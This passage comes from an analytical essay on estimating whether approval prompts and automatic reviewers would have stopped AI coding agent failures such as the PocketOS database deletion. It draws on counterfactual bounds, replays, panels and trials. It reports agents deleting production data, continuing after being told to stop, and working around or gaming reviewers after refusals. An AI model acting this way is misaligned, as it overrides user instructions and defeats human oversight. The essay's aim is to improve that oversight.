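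In the logged run, data loss finished first, at some time T. Review halves the probability of data loss, which moves its finishing time to 2T. Success keeps its old finishing time, which must be later than T. The time for an unfinished task shrinks by a third, so it must be later than 2T/3. Data loss still wins if neither of the others finishes before 2T, and the chance of that is

e^(−0.6 × (2T − T)) × e^(−0.3 × (2T − 2T/3)) = e^(−T).

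T has density e^(−T), so the average chance is the integral of e^(−2T), or 50%. The same calculation gives a 27% chance of success and a 23% chance of an unfinished task.

But other models fit the table equally well. One reviewer might turn ten data losses into unfinished tasks and change nothing else. Another might turn ten data losses into successes and also stop ten good runs from finishing. Both produce the table exactly and satisfy counterfactual stability. A run that lost data would have had no chance of succeeding with the first reviewer and a 50% chance with the second. The 27% comes from the choice of noise model, so no amount of data on failure rates could confirm it.

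Oberst and Sontag acknowledge this. They give an example with four outcomes in which two models agree on every probability, but one implies that the third outcome would certainly have happened and the other implies that the fourth certainly would have.

### Bounding over every noise model

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model can give. If outcome i happened and had probability p_i, and outcome j has probability p′_j under the other action, then without further assumptions the chance that j would have happened instead lies between

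max(0, [p′_j − (1 − p_i)]/p_i) and min(1, p′_j/p_i).

For the high-risk runs, this again gives 56% to 100%. In the three-outcome case, the probability that review would have saved the data is between 50% and 100%, while the probability of a successful run could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Analysts can narrow such ranges by assuming a second condition as well as stability. Under this condition, an outcome that was possible but didn't happen can't be more likely in the counterfactual run than it is for that action in general. The chance of success in the example then lies between 20% and 60%. However, the condition excludes the first reviewer, under whom half of the runs that lost data would have ended with the task unfinished, compared with 30% of reviewed runs overall. A cautious reviewer who blocks dangerous commands might behave that way, so the condition is hard to defend here, and Lally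 and colleagues allow analysts to drop it.

The bounds are much narrower when the environment is predictable. In a simulated grid world where moves usually went as intended, the bounds were 0.10 wide on average with no extra assumptions, compared with 0.65 in a far more random version.

These calculations assume the probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also accounts for the error in estimating them from a limited number of runs. In one test, the true value of a new policy was 333, and the bounds on it averaged 249 and 387 when the probabilities were exact. Estimating the probabilities from 10,000 runs widened the bounds to 183 and 398, while a million runs gave 241 and 389. More data therefore removed most of the sampling error but not the uncertainty about the causal model.

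Their method also finds the fewest action changes that would guarantee a better expected result. In one run that ended in a fire, changing a single action would have avoided the fire in most cases, but reaching the goal required two changes. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed. An investigator who relies on it could conclude that one refusal would have been enough when more actions had to change.

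### When the model leaves something out

None of these bounds protects against a model that omits an important variable. Oberst and Sontag show this with a simulation of sepsis treatment. Simulated patients have four vital signs, doctors can use three treatments, and discharge scores +1 and death −1. They generated 1,000 patient records using a near-optimal treatment policy, then removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records. They fitted a model to the remaining data and used it to find a new policy.

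Weighted importance sampling and the fitted model both rated the new policy above the doctors' policy, although it was worse. The counterfactual trajectories were just as optimistic on average, but they showed which cases to check. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it couldn't take glucose into account, a mistake that a doctor with the full chart would have seen.

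A model fitted to PocketOS's earlier runs would have had a similar gap, because it would have had no record of what the token could do. Counterfactual trajectories are therefore more useful for choosing which incidents to examine by hand than for deciding whether oversight would have prevented a particular one.

### What replaying the actual run adds

Replay removes much of the need for a model, because the restored run contains the real credential, files and command. Suppose investigators restore a failed run at its checkpoint many times. When they block the command, 80% of the continuations succeed. When they let it run, 5% do. Putting these rates into Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability that a refusal would have prevented the failure of between

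(80 − 5)/95 = 79% and 80/95 = 84%.

The range was 56% to 100% when the only evidence was the failure rates of similar runs. The low success rate of the agent's own action narrows the range, as in the replay experiments.

The 79% to 84% estimate assumes that the reviewer refuses. If the failure would still happen after an approval, the probability of prevention is that estimate multiplied by the chance of a refusal. Suppose 20 people with the same job as the reviewer see what the prompt would have shown, and 12 refuse. The best estimate is then 47% to 51%. But 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true refusal rate of 36% to 81%, so the full range is about 28% to 68%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what the reviewer would have decided, which snapshots don't record.

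Some uncertainty about the software also remains, because restored copies that pass every check may still generate different random values. When Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to two such copies, the printed responses matched but the stored data differed. Giving both copies the same random seed before the request removed the difference.

It is unclear what "the same luck" means for a language model after a refusal. The agent reads new text and writes a new reply, and the effect of reusing the old random numbers depends on how the sampling code turns numbers into words. An investigator can reasonably report how often the continuations succeed, but should not present any one of them as what would have happened.

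### Would an approval prompt have saved the database?

To claim that an approval prompt would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, an investigator would need evidence on six points.

1. **The prompt would have appeared.** The agent deleted the volume with curl, a common tool for sending web requests, which a team might well put on its list of trusted commands. Crane describes the written safety rules in his project's configuration but not its approval settings. A copy of the settings from that day would answer this.

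2. **What the prompt would have displayed.** The command didn't mention production, so any explanation the agent wrote before sending it would matter. If that text described a staging volume, the prompt would probably have repeated the mistake.

3. **Who would have answered, and what that person believed.** Crane, who was watching the agent, didn't know what the token could do. Messages and notes from before the deletion would be better evidence of what he believed about the volume than anything he remembers now.

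4. **How that person usually answered.** A record of earlier prompts would show whether they had refused similar commands or had approved everything.

5. **What the agent would have done after a refusal.** The token would still have worked. Crane also cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction but carried on. Replays with a working copy of the token's permissions could show how often this agent would have found another way to delete the volume.

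6. **Which harm the prompt would have prevented.** Because Railway later recovered the data, a prompt could have prevented only the outage, which lasted more than 30 hours according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

The published accounts settle the sixth point and part of the second and third, but they aren't enough to say confidently whether oversight would have prevented the incident. An average from another company's log wouldn't supply the missing information, because it would describe different reviewers responding to different prompts.

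### A panel that doesn't know how the run ended

The obvious way to estimate whether a reviewer would have refused the command is to show it to some engineers and ask whether they would refuse it. They have to decide without knowing what happened when it ran, to avoid hindsight bias.

When Canale and Soulis mixed successful runs with failures to test their live supervisors, they matched the two groups by task type and difficulty so that a supervisor couldn't use either to tell which runs had failed. However, 18 of the 25 successful runs came from one agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which had produced none of the failures. A supervisor could in principle have used that agent's writing style as a clue that a run was successful.

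A company can adapt the method for human reviewers. All the runs should come from the same version of the agent, and each record should end just before the pending action. Some of the successful runs need to contain similar commands, such as deletions that turned out to be harmless, or the incident will stand out. The proportion of failures should also be realistic, because people who expect trouble read more carefully. To match the 16% failure rate of unreviewed high-risk runs in the worked log, a set of 25 would contain the incident, three other failures and 21 successes.

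The gate's own rule should determine where each record stops, because an investigator who picks the checkpoint after the event will tend to pick the one where the danger is easiest to see. The panel should see what the real prompt would have displayed, in the same format, and have about as much time to answer. For a well-known incident, the company also has to change names and other details, and afterwards ask the reviewers whether they recognised it. It should exclude the answers of those who did.

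The refusals on the successful runs are just as important. If 60% of the panel refuse the fatal deletion and 10% refuse the harmless ones, the prompt gave them enough information to tell the two apart. If 60% refuse in each case, a prompt might still have saved the data, but only because these reviewers refuse most deletions, including those that a task needs.

Each reviewer can judge the incident only once, so the size of the panel limits the precision. To estimate a refusal rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a company would need around 90 reviewers who hadn't heard of the incident, and most companies don't have that many. A small panel can still rule out extreme claims. If 8 of 20 suitable engineers approve the command without knowing what it did, nobody can fairly say that every competent reviewer would have refused it.

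## Allowing for how reviewers and agents respond to a new oversight rule

Estimates from logs and replays assume that reviewers would answer under a new rule as they did under the old one. But the new rule changes how many requests reviewers receive and how many of those are dangerous, which may change how closely they read. It may also change what the agent asks for and what its users let it do. Panel estimates have a similar problem, because an engineer who reads 25 records for a panel will probably read them more carefully than one who answers hundreds of prompts a week between other jobs.

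### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by coding agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox. The other 720 went to a second language model for review, which refused seven. If the model was right about all 720, a careful human would have approved 99% of them.

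Many users skip some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may arise because people who trusted the agent from the start kept using it longer.

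*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often approvals go wrong.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

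To measure what reviewers miss, researchers have to know in advance which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, the automatic reviewer that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

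The testers had less to lose than a developer working on a real database, so they may have read less carefully. Still, the result shows how much the estimates depend on the reviewers. In the invented example log, review cuts the failure rate of high-risk runs from 16% to 7%. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of the failures would cut the rate only to about 14%, even if every refusal kept the run from failing.

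What the prompt displays makes a large difference to how reviewers judge requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user wanted the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent copied raw invoice rows into a report and then asked to send it to the auditor. The request looked harmless to anyone who didn't know what was in the report.

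| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

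Compared with the exact details alone, the full log reduced harmful approvals by a quarter and the last prompt reduced them by 44%, but the volunteers took longer with both. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Real reviewers see far fewer harmful requests than the volunteers did, so these results may overstate how alert reviewers would be at work.

Reviewers are also poor judges of their own performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. So when an engineer says after an incident that they would have noticed the problem, that is weak evidence that they would have. The programmers spent 10.8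 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

Detection rates were lower still when an attacker had compromised the agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people working with such agents on realistic tasks. Of these, 8.6% perceived the attack and 2.7% identified it correctly. Better displays don't always improve detection. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. Its new display helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

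These studies used different tasks and defined success differently, so a company can't apply a detection rate from one of them to its own reviewers.

### When reviewing everything is worse

Evidence on workload is more limited. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects, where people reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no sign of AI use but under 30% of those from heavily automated contributors. The projects did not assign these workloads at random either.

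Much of the rest is opinion or advice. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, written by an executive at a networking company, argues that approval can become a ritual but doesn't measure what reviewers miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sensibly recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, but it doesn't show how detection falls as the number of reviews rises, which an analyst needs to know.

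In the worked log, reviewing everything would raise the number of reviews from 1,000 to 10,000. At 33 seconds each, the median for the last prompt in the table, this would take 92 hours instead of nine. Reviewers would also see fewer problems per request, because about 13% of the runs in the old queue would have failed without review, compared with 4% of all runs.

With no reviews, the reweighted log gives 424 failures in 10,000 runs. Reviewing everything prevents 228 of them if reviewers stay as effective as before. Reviewing only the 1,600 high-risk runs prevents 144, which leaves 280 failures, or 2.80%. If reviewing everything keeps only a share k of its benefit, the number of failures is

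424 − 228k.

More than 280 runs would fail if k were below about 63% (144/228). If the benefit fell in proportion to the testers' detection rate, which dropped from 17% to 5%, k would be 29% and about 357 runs would fail. That is slightly more than the 350 failures under the old gate, which required a tenth as many reviews.

The 63% threshold assumes that reviewers remain as effective with 1,600 runs as with 1,000. If they keep only 90% of their benefit at that load, the threshold for reviewing everything drops to 57%. The estimated benefit of reviewing low-risk runs is based on only two observed failures. If reviewing those runs prevents nothing, any loss of attention makes reviewing everything the worse option.

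Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off with an assumed fatigue curve. The reviewer catches everything for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. With C = 25 and a set of 125 difficult actions, sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action lets 57% of the dangerous ones through.

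Suppose the reviewers in the worked log followed this curve and started every shift fresh, and the benefit of their reviews was proportional to their reliability. Each reviewer could then handle at most 82 runs per shift and still keep 63% of the benefit. At that load, reviewing everything would take 122 shifts to match the high-risk rule's benefit, while the high-risk rule would take 64 shifts of 25 runs. Turan assumed the curve instead of fitting it to data from people, and knew of no measured curve for this kind of review. To measure one, a company could randomly assign reviewers different daily loads and compare how many planted dangerous requests they catch.

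### A language model in the reviewer's place

A language model that is good at replacing a company's reviewers may be bad at predicting what they would do. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. It agreed with the testers on only 247 of 1,053 commands (23%), so it would have predicted their decisions poorly. Its detection rate also stayed flat as sessions grew longer, so a company using it to predict reviewers' decisions would miss any effect of fatigue.

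The evidence for automatic reviewers as replacements is better, but they still miss some dangerous actions. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. That version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

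Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's automatic reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This shows that the reviewer seldom blocks requests that users would allow, but not how well it catches bad ones, because users may have been wrong to approve some of the requests. To measure that, they used artificial cases, and the reviewer refused 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

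Researchers have tested language models more thoroughly as stand-ins for an agent's customers than for its reviewers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a scale of similarity to human behaviour and feedback, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the agent made a mistake, the models tended to change course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. If simulated reviewers did the same, estimates based on them would understate how often people object.

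The choice of stand-in also affects the results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Turan asked a language model to judge the same 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. The analyst can therefore influence the answer by choosing the role. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) is more encouraging. Its models generally agreed with the majority of people about which access requests to allow, although their biases differed.

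A company can test a model that stands in for human reviewers by giving the model and a group of reviewers the same prompts, in the same order and with the same information. It should compare their refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, because a model that approved everything would agree with 97% of Claude Code users' decisions but be useless for predicting what they catch. Reviewers also disagree with one another, so the model's accuracy should be judged against how well one group of people predicts another. The company should then change the prompt or the workload and check whether the model predicts how people's answers change, because the estimate depends on that change.

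### How agents and users adjust

An agent that keeps training under a new rule may learn when asking for help increases its reward, and a log from before that training won't show the resulting changes in its behavior. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a human who takes over succeeds 90% of the time. Deferring then has an expected reward of 0.8, minus any penalty for deferring. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent does best by deferring whenever its own chance of success is below 87.5%. With a penalty of 0.5, it does best by deferring only below 65%, so it stops asking for help on many tasks that a human would do better. If the training instead adds a bonus of 0.1 for deferring, the agent does best by deferring even when its own chance of success is 94%, although the human is less likely to succeed.

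Agents can also adapt within a run. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval step as an obstacle. OpenAI's agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals, but the same persistence could lead it to look for a harmful way around a refusal. OpenAI therefore monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and stops a run after repeated refusals.

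*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the possibility that agents' writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as their users tire. It suggests tracking the agent's style alongside signs of user fatigue, and checking whether users disagree with the agent less over time. These are proposed measurements, so they don't establish how often agents' writing changes in this way.

Users may also take more risks because a reviewer exists. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but doesn't say how much of the increase auto mode caused. In the worked log, reviewing only high-risk runs lowers the failure rate from 3.5% to 2.8%. If users responded by starting 25% more runs, 12,500 runs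 at 2.8% would produce 350 failures, as many as before, although the company would get more work done per failure.

### Rare disasters and new versions

A log that contains no catastrophe gives little information about how to prevent one. If none of the 10,000 runs in the worked log destroyed a production database, reweighting would estimate a rate of zero under every rule. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, the upper end of a 95% interval. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 and a new gate halved it, a company would need about 470,000 runs with the gate and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

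An analyst can instead break the disaster into steps that happen more often. Suppose an agent proposes a destructive command in one run in 2,000, reviewers approve 80% of these commands, and a quarter of the approved commands reach production data. The disaster rate is 1 in 10,000 runs. Raising the refusal rate from 20% to 60% would halve it, if the newly refused commands are as likely to reach production data as those still approved. The analyst can measure the refusal rate by planting test commands, without waiting for a disaster. These tests can't reveal an unknown route to production, such as the PocketOS token.

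A new version of the agent can make an old estimate obsolete even when failures are common. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the number of times staff stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An estimate from August would not describe the agent or its reviewers in December. Automatic reviewers also change quickly. When Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with OpenAI's reviewer in August 2026, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version a week earlier that could change the results.

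More data from the old version doesn't solve this problem. A company can rerun the same test tasks and planted requests on each new version, but it still has to assume that the new agent won't make kinds of mistakes that the tests don't cover.

### Putting the estimate to the test

The best check is to try the new rule on part of the live traffic and compare the results with the estimate. The company should first record the expected failure rate, the definition of failure, the agent version and the end date, so that it is harder to adjust the analysis afterwards to fit the results. For the rule that reviews only high-risk runs, the failure rate predicted from the worked log is 2.80%, with a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 3.2%. If 3.4% of runs failed in a trial of 10,000, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the company should suspect a hidden confounder or a change in behaviour.

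The effect the company measures depends on what it randomises. If it randomises single runs, the same reviewer works under both rules, and habits formed under one affect decisions under the other. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, analyse this problem for people who receive an algorithm's advice. They show that randomising single decisions gives biased results if people come to trust the advice too much, start ignoring alerts or gradually learn when to rely on it. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

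They separate four effects, which also apply to reviewers working under a new gate. Suppose a trial gives these failure rates in the same week (the numbers are invented):

| Reviewers' experience | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Always under the old rule | 3.5% |
| First week under the new rule | 2.4% |
| Eighth week under the new rule | 3.1% |
| Back under the old rule after seven weeks under the new one | 3.9% |

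The *immediate effect* is 2.4 − 3.5 = −1.1 points. The *habituation effect*, the change from repeated exposure, is 3.1 − 2.4 = +0.7 points. Their sum is the *global effect*, −0.4 points, which is the change the company would get if it kept the rule. A one-week trial would have made the rule look almost three times as effective as it is. The *skilling effect* is 3.9 − 3.5 = +0.4 points, so reviewers who go back to the old rule do worse than those who never left it.

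Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to estimate all four. Some people work under the new rule throughout and some under the old one, while others switch to the new rule or back to the old one at staggered, randomly assigned times. The design assumes that one reviewer's rule doesn't affect another's decisions, so a company may have to randomise whole teams if reviewers share a queue.

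Randomising reviewers instead of single runs requires a larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3.5% to 2.8%, a company that randomised single runs would need about 9,800 runs under each rule. If it randomised reviewers who each handle 500 runs, even a correlation of 0.002 between the outcomes of one reviewer's runs would double that number.

A live trial can also reveal unexpected reactions. In the trial reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), showing reviewers AI-written patches lengthened code reviews by 5.5%, apparently because reviewers felt obliged to check them. Collapsing the patches so that reviewers saw them only on request removed the delay.

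A company can keep planting requests after the trial ends. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends mixing materially wrong proposals into reviewers' queues and blocking them before they take effect. The planted requests have to look real and be rare enough that reviewers don't start watching for them. Measuring a detection rate of about 14% to within five percentage points takes around 180 planted requests. If one in every 200 prompts is planted, reaching that number takes 36,000 prompts, so a small company would have to accept a less precise estimate.

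No published study seems to have estimated the effect of human review of agents from a log and then checked the estimate in a randomised trial. Anthropic's figures come closest. In its planted-command experiment, people let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11.0%, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, a ratio of less than three to one. Both comparisons favour auto mode, but this doesn't validate either figure, because they measure different things and users chose their own mode in the real sessions.

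Research on peer review gives some idea of how wrong an observational estimate can be. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined whether reviewers who used language models favoured papers written with their help. The apparent effect was 0.38 rating points across all papers, but about 0.10 among reviews of the same paper. About three quarters of the original figure came from differences between the papers.
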